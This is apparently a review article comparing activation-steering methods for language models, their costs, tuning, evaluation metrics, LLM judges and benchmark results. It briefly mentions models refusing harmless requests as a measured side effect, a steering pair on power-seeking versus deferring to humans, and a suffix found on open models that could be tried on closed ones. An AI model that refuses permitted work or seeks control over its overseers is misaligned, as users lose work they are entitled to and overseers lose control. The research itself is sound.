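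Finding a suffix requires more access to the model than steering does. The search has to read hidden states, add the vector to create the targets, and compute gradients. Using the finished suffix only requires typing it, so someone could search on an open-weight model and try the result on a closed one. However, Akar tested transfer only between open models, and the 5% result shows that transfer can fail.

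The result weakens Turner and colleagues' argument that steering differs from prompting because tokens are discrete, since ordinary tokens came close to reproducing a vector's effect. But a user can just ask a model to answer in German, so the experiment doesn't show that text can replace a vector whose effect is hard to describe.

### Memory and computing time

Steering vectors take up much less memory than the information a model stores about demonstrations in its prompt. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a key, which is used to determine how much the token influences later ones, and a value, which contains the information passed on to them. The model keeps both in memory so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token.

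Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and its hidden states, keys and values each have 4,096 numbers per layer. A 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes, which gives these sizes:

| What the computer stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for one layer | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8 kilobytes |
| A vector for all layers | 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 262 kilobytes |
| Keys and values for one token | 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 524 kilobytes |
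| Keys and values for 300 tokens of demonstrations | 300 × 524 kilobytes | 157 megabytes |

The demonstrations take up 600 times as much memory as an in-context vector. If 100 people use the model at once and each has a separate copy of the demonstrations, the copies need 15.7 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes for the model's weights.

However, people who use the same demonstrations don't need separate copies. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when every prompt starts with the same 300 tokens, the computer can process them once and keep one copy for everybody. This is called prefix caching, and vLLM lists it as a feature for the Kimi K3 model. With one shared copy, the total for 100 people falls back to 157 megabytes, about 1% of the size of the weights.

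Caching also removes most of the difference in computing time. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so 300 tokens take about 4 trillion operations in a 7-billion-parameter model. With a shared cache, the model does this work once instead of with every request. It still has to read the stored keys and values whenever it generates a token, while applying an in-context vector means adding only 131,072 numbers per token.

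The demonstrations also take up 300 tokens of the context window, about 7% of Llama 2's 4,096. Steering saves this space, but Turner and colleagues call that a small benefit now that some models have context windows of millions of tokens.

Vectors save the most memory when every user has different demonstrations. A thousand users' in-context vectors would take up 262 megabytes, compared with 157 gigabytes for the keys and values of a thousand sets of demonstrations. But in-context vectors can make caching less useful. They change the hidden states of every token in the prompt, so two users with different vectors can't share stored keys and values even if their prompts begin with the same text. CAA, as Panickssery and colleagues designed it, avoids this problem because it doesn't change the hidden states of the user's prompt.

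### How many examples each method needs

The methods differ widely in how much text they need for one vector:

| Method | Texts |
|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts, which can be single words |
| In-context vector | Five demonstration pairs in the original procedure |
| CAA | 290 to 1,000 pairs for the behaviours described earlier |
| Function vector | 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, plus 25 with shuffled answers |

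The figures for function vectors come from Brumley and colleagues, who followed Todd and colleagues' procedure. Finding the right attention heads also takes far more computation than subtracting hidden states. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so replacing each one separately in 25 prompts takes 25,600 runs of the model. Brumley and colleagues considered testing other numbers of shuffled prompts, but this would have taken too much computation, and early trials showed no significant benefit.

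One pair of prompts is enough to compute an activation-addition vector, but the first pair a user tries may not work. Turner and colleagues found most of their published pairs within minutes by trying different prompts. Of the twelve vectors they thought worth showing, they left out one because its first three outputs were unimpressive. For each of the others, they printed the most convincing of the first three pairs of outputs. A typical first attempt will probably give worse results than these examples.

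In-context vectors need enough examples, and the examples must be in a suitable format. Brumley and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat capitalise words, which it did 28.8% of the time without steering. A vector from five pairs in the original format lowered this to 25.9%. They then wrote both sides of each pair as a question with an answer, using random text as the wrong answer and the capitalised word as the right one, and accuracy rose to 66.5%.

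The same question-and-answer format could destroy the model's ability to write when used for detoxification or changing sentiment, even at low strengths, so the researchers went back to plain pairs of sentences for these tasks. The vectors seemed to pick up the format of the examples along with the task. A user may need only a handful of demonstrations, but has to find out which format suits the task.

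Preparing the sentence pairs also takes some work. Besides the respectful versions of toxic sentences, Brumley and colleagues had GPT-4 write short negative and positive versions of 1,000 customer reviews. CAA's multiple-choice questions and activation addition's single words don't require a rewritten version of each text.

### An ability the model already has

Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, but they think it can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach. In their thought experiment, a model learns to imitate eloquent poets and mathematicians who write awkwardly. It may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics, but it correctly treats eloquent mathematical prose as unlikely because its training data contained none. Perhaps no prompt would produce such prose, but a vector could activate both abilities at once. This is speculation, but it shows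 that a model's existing abilities can include a combination it has never produced.

Gaps in what a model has learned are harder to work around. Akar first wanted to make models answer in Turkish, but switched to German because the models' Turkish was too weak. But a language doesn't have to be common in the training data. German made up only 0.17% of Llama 2's data, still the largest share of any identified language after English.

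Goedecke makes a broader argument against vectors for abilities such as intelligence. If someone replaced all of GPT-2's activations with those of a much stronger model with the same architecture, the answers would improve, but only because the stronger model was now producing them. Similarly, a vector that made a weak model intelligent would have to contain most of what that model lacks. Goedecke expects the same problem with a vector for knowledge of a particular codebase, which a model would probably need fine-tuning to learn. Nobody has proved that such vectors are impossible, but a few thousand numbers that stay the same for every question can hold little detailed knowledge.

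### Finding a layer and strength

For activation addition, the user has to choose a layer and a strength. Trying every whole-number pair in the ranges that Turner and colleagues usually searched would mean testing 342 combinations, each on several prompts. The in-context vector goes into every layer, so the user chooses only the strength and the number of demonstrations.

The expense-management company Ramp ran a larger search for Steer, a website where people can type in any concept and talk to a model steered towards it. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how Ramp tested eight sets of layers in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at five strengths, with four concepts and eight prompts. This produced 1,280 outputs. These are some of the results:

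| Layers that received the vector | Strength | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, spread out | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 neighbouring middle layers | 0.75 | 13% |
| 38 layers, from 16 to 53 | 0.35 | 73% |
| 12 neighbouring late layers | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 neighbouring middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 100% |

Adding a vector at more layers changes the hidden states more, even at the same strength, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of Ramp's choice of layers. It does show how badly an untested setting can fail. Ramp's choice, layers 23, 29, 35, 41 and 47, doesn't carry over to other models. In Gemma 3, attention at these layers covers the whole text instead of only the last 1,024 tokens. When Ramp earlier used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, steering too strongly towards "pizza" could make the model switch to Mandarin in the middle of an answer.

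A setting may not even carry over to another concept in the same model. Ramp first chose three strengths that worked for the concept "Ramp" and reused them for every other concept. A strength that gently moved Qwen towards expense management could make its text incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. Turner and colleagues, however, found settings stable enough that a user doesn't need a new search for each use.

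Part of Ramp's problem was that the vectors had different lengths. In its experience, abstract concepts such as absurdism gave shorter vectors than concrete ones such as marine biology, so the same multiplier had a weaker effect. Scaling every vector to the same length would fix this. Wu and colleagues did so in AxBench but still chose a separate strength for each concept.

The best strength can also depend on the prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several papers in which one fixed strength gave poor results on varied inputs. It proposes predicting whether a setting will work before the model finishes writing, so the search can abandon bad settings early.

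Every search needs a way to compare outputs. This is easy for a task like naming capitals, where Brumley and colleagues checked whether the first word was correct. For detoxification and sentiment, they used classifiers, which are models trained to label texts. Steer has to handle any concept a visitor types in, so no ready-made classifier would cover them all. Ramp scored outputs by how coherent a language model judged them to be and how often they contained keywords for the concept. Scoring by keywords alone would have favored outputs that repeated "pizza" endlessly. ZenML notes that Ramp relied on the language model instead of human readers, so the quality of its settings depends on how well that model judges coherence.

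## How is the quality of steered text measured?

Evaluating a steered model takes more than one measure, because the evaluation has to establish whether the text shows the target property, whether it is good text that answers the request, and whether the model keeps its other abilities. Suppose someone uses a vector to steer a model towards positive sentiment and asks it to review a restaurant. If it writes "great food great food great food", the text is positive but useless as a review. The model might also write a charming review but have become worse at arithmetic, which nobody would notice from the review.

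### The target property

Researchers often run the output through a classifier and report the success rate, the share of texts that receive the intended label. Turner and colleagues used the SiEBERT classifier for sentiment and the Perspective API for toxicity. Such classifiers don't check whether a text makes sense, so Subramani and colleagues' garbled sentence about a "bitter taste" would probably count as a successful change to negative sentiment. A model can also score well on toxicity by writing nothing, since a blank line isn't toxic.

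Classifiers can become unreliable on text unlike their training data, as heavily steered text often is. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models that summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers, and scored most properties with at least two tools. When they combined steering with prompts in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the scores from their two readability models diverged at steering strengths above 2, where the text was breaking down.

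For tasks with one correct answer, Brumley and colleagues checked whether the first word of the output was the answer. If the answer is "Paris", this check counts "The capital is Paris" as wrong and "Paris Paris Paris" as right. When the prompt was a natural sentence, they accepted the answer anywhere in the output, so both of these would count as right, as would a list of every capital in Europe.

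### Fluency and repetition

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They compute it with a second, unsteered model, because the steered model would assign a high probability to its own text. Turner and colleagues used OpenAI's davinci-002. Broken grammar raises perplexity, but repetition can lower it, because repeated text is easy to predict once the repetition has started.

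Other measures look for repetition directly. Dist-1 is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and Dist-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words. Generation entropy, which Brumley and colleagues used, is a weighted average of the entropies of word pairs and word triples. For pairs, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of the text's pairs that are the pair g. H is zero if every pair is the same and highest if every pair is different.

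In this invented example, the second model scores three texts of nine words each. It gives every word of the normal sentence a probability of 0.1 and every word of the scrambled sentence 0.001. In the text that loops, it gives the first four words probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and each of the other five 0.9.

| Text | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Entropy of pairs | Entropy of triples |
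|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was hot and the bread tasted fresh" | 10 | 0.89 | 1 | 3 | 2.81 |
| "great food great food great food great food great" | 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.99 |
| "soup the hot bread fresh was and tasted the" | 1,000 | 0.89 | 1 | 3 | 2.81 |

The loop has the best perplexity of the three, but its Dist-2 is only 2/8 and the entropy of its word pairs is only 1 bit, because its eight pairs are "great food" four times and "food great" four times. Entropy and Dist-2 don't distinguish the scrambled sentence from the normal one, while perplexity easily does. Perplexity and a repetition measure are therefore much more informative together than either is alone.

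Entropy and Dist-2 also depend on length. The maximum entropy is 3 for eight pairs and 7 for 128, so scores are only comparable between texts of similar length. The intended effect of steering can also look like damage on these metrics. Braun and colleagues note that summaries in simpler language repeat more words because they use a smaller vocabulary.

### Relevance and truth

To check whether a continuation stays on topic, Turner and colleagues use a separate model to turn the prompt and the continuation into vectors a and b that represent their meanings, then compute the cosine similarity:

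cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A continuation that repeats the prompt word for word scores 1 for similarity to the prompt, while the unsteered 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model averaged about 0.43 on film reviews. Successful steering can lower the score. If the prompt is about dogs and the vector steers toward weddings, a continuation that mentions weddings will usually be less similar to the prompt.

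For summaries, researchers can compare the output with one written by a person. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares vectors for the words, so a paraphrase can still score well. Both can penalise harmless rewording. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate some of their steered summaries and compared its ratings with BERTScore:

| Steering strength | BERTScore | Faithfulness to the source, rated by GPT-5 mini |
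|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The first drop in BERTScore came with almost no loss of faithfulness, while a slightly larger second drop came with a serious one.

Fluent falsehoods are the hardest failures to detect. One article in the same experiments was about the airline Finnair, which had faced criticism on social media for claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With a vector for positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This sentence is positive, grammatical and on topic, so it would score well with a sentiment classifier and on perplexity, entropy and probably cosine similarity. Someone has to compare it with the article to find the error.

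### Abilities the vector wasn't meant to change

Turner and colleagues tested factual recall on 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. The model reads a prompt and predicts the next word, and P@K is the share of prompts for which the correct word is among its K most probable predictions. If steering moves the correct word from first place to ninth, P@1 gets worse but P@10 doesn't change, so they plotted P@K for a range of K. They ran this test only with the wedding vector. The test also checks only one word per prompt, so a model could pass it and still write nonsense after that word.

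MMLU has a similar limitation. It tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and a model can pick the right letter even if it can no longer write a readable paragraph. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't show that steering has no side effects.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, combine many such tests in a benchmark called SteerScope, which measures the target effect separately from eleven side effects. One side effect is fluency, five concern abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, and five concern safety and reliability, including social bias, truthfulness and whether the model refuses harmless requests. For each side effect, they subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's, after reversing measures where lower is better, and divide by the measure's range. They then average the eleven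 results with equal weight.

An average of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by 10% of their ranges on average. However, if fluency fell from perfect to zero and nothing else changed, the average would be only 1/11, or about 0.09. Improvements in some measures can also cancel damage in others, so the separate scores are often more useful than the average.

### LLM judges and the harmonic mean

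A language model can judge properties for which nobody has trained a classifier. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o mini give each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score C measures how well the response incorporates the concept.
- The instruction score I measures whether the response is related to the request.
- The fluency score F measures how natural the language is.

The judge gives each score separately and has to write an explanation first. Wu and colleagues found that this works much better than asking for a number directly. When they tried a single combined rating, the judge usually did not penalize a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. The fluency score is needed because disconnected fragments can mention both the concept and the topic of the request.

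The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score S is the harmonic mean of the three scores, or 0 if any of them is 0. For example, scores of 2, 2, and 1 give S = 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 2, and 0 give S = 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

| Scores, in any order | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 1.67 | 1.5 |
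| (2, 1, 1) | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 1.33 | 0 |

This scoring favors responses that are acceptable in all three respects over those that are excellent in two and fail in the third. An unsteered model that answers perfectly without mentioning the concept gets 0, as does a steered model that only repeats the concept's name. Since no response can score between 0 and 1, a method whose responses average 0.3 must have scored 0 on at least 70% of them. The average therefore depends heavily on how often responses avoid a 0, so the judge's choice between 0 and 1 is especially important.

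The result also depends on when scores are averaged across responses. Suppose one response scores (2, 2, 0) and another (0, 2, 2). Each has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each of the three scores across the responses first gives (1, 2, 1), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2, although neither response was acceptable. SteerScope, which also reports this score, calculates it for each response before averaging.

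None of the three scores measures truth. The instruction score measures only whether the response is on topic, and the judge's prompt excludes coherence and informativeness. In one AxBench example, the request was to explain natural selection and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. A model steered with a sparse autoencoder's vector wrote that "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the event's attendees. This response scored (1, 1, 2), or 1.2 overall. A prompted model that did explain natural selection, in a cheerful tone, scored (1, 2, 2), or 1.5 overall.

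A benchmark can also set a minimum quality instead of combining the scores. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) steers emotions and personality traits, and reports the strongest target effect at which fluency and relevance to the prompt are both above 85 out of 100. This suits a user who has a fixed standard for the text. But a setting with a fluency of 84 is excluded, and raising fluency from 86 to 100 doesn't improve the result, so the paper also reports results for other thresholds.

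### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Human ratings are expensive for a benchmark as large as AxBench, which produces 70,000 outputs for one method at one layer (14 strengths × 10 instructions × 500 concepts). *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a check in which 30 people each received £5.40 to rate 40 short steered texts. At that rate, rating each AxBench output once would cost about £9,500.

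In that check, people and the judge rated 200 requests that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 had written while steered to sound more like a human user. The correlation between their ratings was 0.80 overall and 0.80 for brevity, but only 0.44 for informality. People also agreed with each other least about informality, so the judge may not be the main cause of the low correlation. The judge gave lower scores than people, averaging 1.63 for unsteered text compared with 2.23. The strongest steering raised scores by similar amounts, 1.76 points for the judge and 1.54 for people, so the judge was better at measuring changes than absolute levels.

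Other checks suggest that judges are better at recognising the target property than at rating fluency. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with one human annotator 94% of the time about whether a concept was present. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, reports these rates of agreement between people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 outputs:

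| Property | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 99% |
| Topic | 97% |
| Formality | 89% |
| Fluency | 73% |

The annotators saw the judge's labels before marking whether they agreed, which may have made agreement more likely. Fluency also had five levels, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between positive and negative.

The choice of judge can matter too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), kappa was 0.51 between people and the LLM judge, but only 0.39 between different LLM judges. Agreement is higher when the categories are easier to tell apart. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* sorts outputs into understeered, successfully steered and oversteered. One of its oversteered examples, for a vector that adds emojis, is just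 a row of emojis. Kappa between the judge and people was 0.83 on 600 outputs.

*MetaSteer* (2026) raises the different concern that steering studies often use the same model to generate text and to grade it. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini both writes the positive examples and judges the results, so a method that copies that model's style might score too high. SteerScope partly avoids this by having DeepSeek-V3.2 write the examples, though GPT-4o mini is still the judge.

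LLM judges seem adequate for ranking methods that clearly differ. In a study by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated 296 outputs and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a blinded test of three methods in which 10 people rated responses to 50 prompts, and their ratings showed the same trends as the judge's. A small difference in fluency between two methods is harder to trust without human ratings.

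### Multiple choice or free text

Many tests of steering measure only the probability of an answer letter. These tests take little compute and need no judge, but they can't detect repetition or bad grammar because the output is a single token. They can also make an effect look larger or smaller than it would be in use. When there are two possible answers, a vector that raises the probability of the wanted answer from 10% to 45% doesn't change which answer is more likely, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% does, despite having a much smaller effect on the probability.

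The same benchmark can use either format. TruthfulQA, for example, contains questions that many people answer with a misconception. SteerScope has the model choose between two answers, while Xenos and colleagues have it write an answer, which two trained judges rate for truthfulness and informativeness. They multiply the two rates because a model could otherwise score well by giving only noncommittal answers. If 90% of its answers are truthful but only 20% are informative, the score is 18%. The two formats might lead to different conclusions about the same vector.

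### Choosing the steering strength

Which of two methods looks better can depend on the strength at which they are compared, because one may do less damage at a mild target effect and the other at a strong one. Using the same c for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because their vectors can have different lengths. SteerScope tests each adjustable method at a range of strengths and plots side effects against the target effect. One method is clearly better if it has fewer side effects at every level of the target effect. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how strong an effect the user needs.

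Choosing the best steering strength on the same items used for the final score makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a vector has no effect, so the true score is 0.5 at each of the 14 strengths tested, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 14 scores will average about 0.84. On new items, the chosen strength would average 0.5. The bias is smaller if the errors at different strengths are correlated, for example because some prompts are easier than others.

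Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing each strength on one set of instructions and scoring it on another. When Yang and colleagues need a single strength for a method, they choose it on the full English test set, which they acknowledge may make the results somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, because a strength chosen for hundreds of concepts together is less likely to score well by chance than one chosen separately for each concept. However, a single strength puts a method at a disadvantage if its best strength varies by concept.

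Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning. Brumley and colleagues searched over strengths and numbers of demonstrations and reported the best in-context vector for each task. They didn't do the same for function vectors, whose strength isn't adjustable in their procedure. In-context vectors therefore had more chances to score well.

### Sampling settings

The settings used to generate text can hide repetition. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time the token appears. With a penalty of 1, a token that has already appeared five times loses 5 points, which divides its odds relative to any unused token by e⁵, or about 148. The penalty can therefore break a loop that the model would otherwise have continued.

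Turner and colleagues used a frequency penalty of 1 and set top-p to 0.3, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 30% of the probability. For several competing methods, they copied scores from earlier papers, which used no frequency penalty and no top-p restriction. One of those papers also measured perplexity with davinci-001 instead of davinci-002. Differences in fluency between these methods may therefore partly come from the settings or the scoring model. Turner and colleagues did get similar results for their own examples at other settings, chosen by an outside researcher who didn't know the original ones.

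Wu and colleagues apply no repetition penalty because they think ordinary users wouldn't either. They also found that such penalties can make perplexity rise more sharply, perhaps by forcing the model to use less likely words. So a penalty could improve a method's entropy and worsen its perplexity without any change to the vector.

AxBench stops each response after 128 tokens, and Braun and colleagues stop chat summaries after 50, so neither test will detect a steered model that starts to repeat itself only after 200 tokens.

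## What happened when the methods were tested side by side?

Activation addition, CAA and the in-context vector all subtract hidden states from each other and add the result during generation. In their original forms, they differ at almost every step in between:

| | Activation addition | CAA | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | One contrast pair of prompts | Hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with two answers | About five demonstration pairs |
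| How the differences combine | One pair, with a separate difference for each token | Mean | First principal direction |
| Layers changed | One | One | All |
| Tokens changed | The first few of the user's prompt | Every token after the user's prompt | Every token |
| Strength control | A multiplier, usually between 3 and 20 | A multiplier of the mean difference | A multiplier of a vector with length 1 |

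The methods differ conceptually only in the texts they start from. Activation addition and CAA start from two texts that differ in some property, while the in-context vector starts from an input and its desired output. Even this difference is small when the task is to change a text's style, because a rude sentence and its polite version are also two texts that differ in some property.

Researchers often change the other details. Im and Li added principal components at a single layer, *Fractional Reasoning* made its vectors from two contrasting instructions, and some papers add CAA's vector to the user's prompt as well. An in-context vector that used the mean difference and changed only one layer would be very close to CAA.

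The names can also be misleading. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes activation addition as changing one token position, but Turner and colleagues' version changes several. In EasySteer, a software library by Xu and colleagues, the "Center PCA" option gives the same uncentred direction that the in-context vector uses, despite its name. It subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its states, so if the states differ by d, this leaves d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so centring them again changes nothing. The other option, "Diff PCA", applies PCA directly to the differences. If the PCA routine centres its data, as most do, this removes what the pairs have in common, which "Center PCA" keeps.

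The vectors can also differ greatly in length. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) estimates that a hidden state with d entries has a length of roughly √d, though the real length varies a lot between models and layers. For 4,096 entries, the estimate is 64, so a vector of length 1 would be less than 2% as long as the state it changes. A mean difference can be many times longer than such a vector, so the paper rescales its principal components before comparing them with other vectors.

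### CAA against in-context vectors

The most direct comparison is in *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which tests a new method, also called GrAInS, against baselines that include CAA and the in-context vector. GrAInS uses gradients to find the tokens that most influence an answer and makes steering vectors from the effect of masking them. All the steering methods used the same 50 examples per benchmark, and the researchers tuned each baseline on held-out questions.

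They used three multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, Toxigen, which concerns toxicity, and FaithEval, which tests whether a model sticks to the context it receives even when that context is misleading. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 34.2% | 51.2% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
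| Llama 3.1 8B | In-context vector | 39.7% | 59.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAA | 44.6% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 51.4% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | In-context vector | 53.1% | 59.7% | 63.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAA | 56.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 62.9% |

CAA scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the in-context vector on TruthfulQA. On Toxigen and FaithEval, the methods were within 1.5 points of each other, and each scored higher in two of the four comparisons. CAA's lead on TruthfulQA mostly disappeared when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from given options. For these written answers, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often an answer was closer to a correct reference than to an incorrect one. For Llama, this was 46.6% with the in-context vector and 46.5% with CAA, and for Qwen it was 49.1% and 49.6%. CAA was designed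 around multiple-choice questions, so that format may favour it.

The methods differed most on MMLU, where CAA lowered Llama's score by 18 points and Qwen's by 12, while the in-context vector lowered them very little. This is surprising, because Turner, who helped develop CAA, had reported that it only slightly lowers MMLU scores. The steering strength may explain the discrepancy, since Nguyen and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark it was meant to improve and could have chosen a strength that helped there but did harm elsewhere. A weaker CAA vector might have kept most of the gain while doing much less harm. Rescaling each steered state to its original length, which Nguyen and colleagues associate with the in-context vector, may also have limited the harm.

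CAA did better in a test of transfer between datasets. Using vectors made from Toxigen, CAA lowered Qwen's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.18 to 2.89, while the in-context vector lowered it to 3.35. Overall, I would not call either method the winner.

These scores don't show which design choice matters, because the two methods differ in several. Nguyen and colleagues varied the choices one at a time in GrAInS, using Qwen on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was 59.9% when they steered every token and 53.9% when they steered only the last token of the prompt. Steering all layers gave 59.9%, and steering the best single layer gave 59.0%. The number of tokens therefore mattered much more than the number of layers, although finding the best layer took a search. The best way to combine the differences is still disputed. The principal direction beat the mean in GrAInS and, in *Steering the Language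 Axis* (2026), at switching a model's output language, but Im and Li found that the mean worked better.

### One pair against many

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, compared CAA with vectors made from a single pair of prompts on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. One pair was "Strategize to maximize control over decision-making processes" and "Actively defer authority to humans to avoid centralized influence". The researchers call these vectors ActAdd, but unlike Turner and colleagues, they record activations only at the last token of each prompt.

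On multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty and power-seeking, CAA produced more of the wanted answers at steering strengths up to about 2 in the small model and 6 in the large one. The single-pair vectors worked poorly in the small model and somewhat better in the large one. However, CAA had an advantage because its vectors came from the same dataset as the test questions.

Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions that resemble what people might ask in practice, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Neither method had a clear effect on these, so part of CAA's lead on the multiple-choice questions may come from the match between the examples and the test. As the steering strength increased, the text lost coherence faster with the single-pair vectors than with CAA.

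They also varied the number of multiple-choice pairs in a CAA vector and measured MMLU scores at strength 2. With one pair, the score fell by 31% in the small model and 60% in the large one. With five pairs, it rose by 3% in the small model and fell by 9% in the large one. Using up to 89 pairs made little further difference.

Hao and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which removes unrelated features from the vector. The answer letter may be the most harmful of these features. In a single pair, the positive answer is either A or B, so the vector can push the model towards that letter, including on MMLU, where the answers are also letters. Activation addition in its original form used pairs such as "Love" and "Hate", which have no answer letters, so it might lower MMLU scores less.

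No published test seems to compare activation addition in that form with in-context vectors. Both methods have toxicity results, but the numbers aren't comparable. Turner and colleagues had the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and reported a toxicity score of 0.112 with activation addition. Their six baselines did not include in-context vectors. For in-context vectors, Brumley and colleagues gave Llama 2 toxic sentences and reported the share of outputs that a different classifier labeled safe.

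### Function vectors against in-context vectors

Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors, which also come from demonstrations. Four of their six tasks have short, exact answers: finding an antonym, finding a synonym, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital. The other two, detoxifying a sentence and turning a negative review into a positive one, are changes of style. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, except for detoxification, where they mainly report results for the version without chat training.

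The four exact tasks were each tested with three kinds of prompt: the query alone, the query after three demonstrations with shuffled answers, and a natural sentence containing the query. Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on every task with every kind of prompt. In-context vectors still did much better than no steering when the prompt was only the query. In natural sentences, they helped with some tasks and did little or nothing for others, while function vectors helped with all four.

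On the style tasks, the in-context vectors did better, and the function vectors made the model worse than it was without steering. The table gives the results for three tasks, with the in-context vectors made from demonstrations in a question-and-answer format:

| Task | Measure | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Correct answers | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
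| | Generation entropy | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.21 |
| Sentiment | Positive outputs | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| | Generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |
| Detoxification | Safe outputs | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| | Generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |

The function vector's result on detoxification was uncertain, with a reported spread of ±33 percentage points. Its result on sentiment was much more consistent.

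The in-context vectors received extra tuning, which makes the function vectors' better results on exact tasks more convincing and the in-context vectors' better results on style less convincing. Brumley and colleagues had also tried changing the strength of the function vectors, but the text became incoherent.

### The format of the demonstrations

The in-context vector scored 66.5% on capitalisation when it was built from pairs that showed the same question first with a random answer and then with the right one. It had done slightly worse than no steering when it was built from plain pairs of words.

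The test prompts also used this question-and-answer format. A plain pair such as "dog" and "Dog" mostly captures the difference between two words, while the longer pair captures the difference between a wrong and a right response to a question, which is closer to what the model has to produce in the test.

The same format often ruined the text on the style tasks. One output from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was mostly the template's answer label, repeated line after line.

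It isn't obvious why the label should appear in the output, since both texts in a pair contain it and subtraction should remove most of its effect. The vector may capture where each text ends. The random answers are one to five words long, while the right answer in a style task is a complete sentence. After a complete answer, a model may be more likely to produce a line break and a new label, so the difference could partly encode that the answer is finished. Adding such a vector at every token would keep pushing the model to start the next item. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why the format did little harm on capitalisation, where the right answer is a single word.

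With plain pairs, the text from the style tasks was much more fluent. The steering was somewhat weaker, but still better than with function vectors. Sentiment results also varied widely with the choice of demonstrations, even when the number of demonstrations and the steering strength stayed the same.

CAA seems less sensitive to format. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made CAA vectors from seven types of prompt and tested them in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. But each question had only two possible answers, so the test couldn't detect the kind of broken text that Brumley and colleagues saw.

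### When broken text counts as safe

In the detoxification task, Brumley and colleagues counted an output as unsafe only if the classifier classified it as unsafe with more than 90% confidence, so uncertain cases counted as safe. One steered model responded to an insulting sentence about politicians by repeating "However, the law", which contains no insult but isn't a polite version of the sentence.

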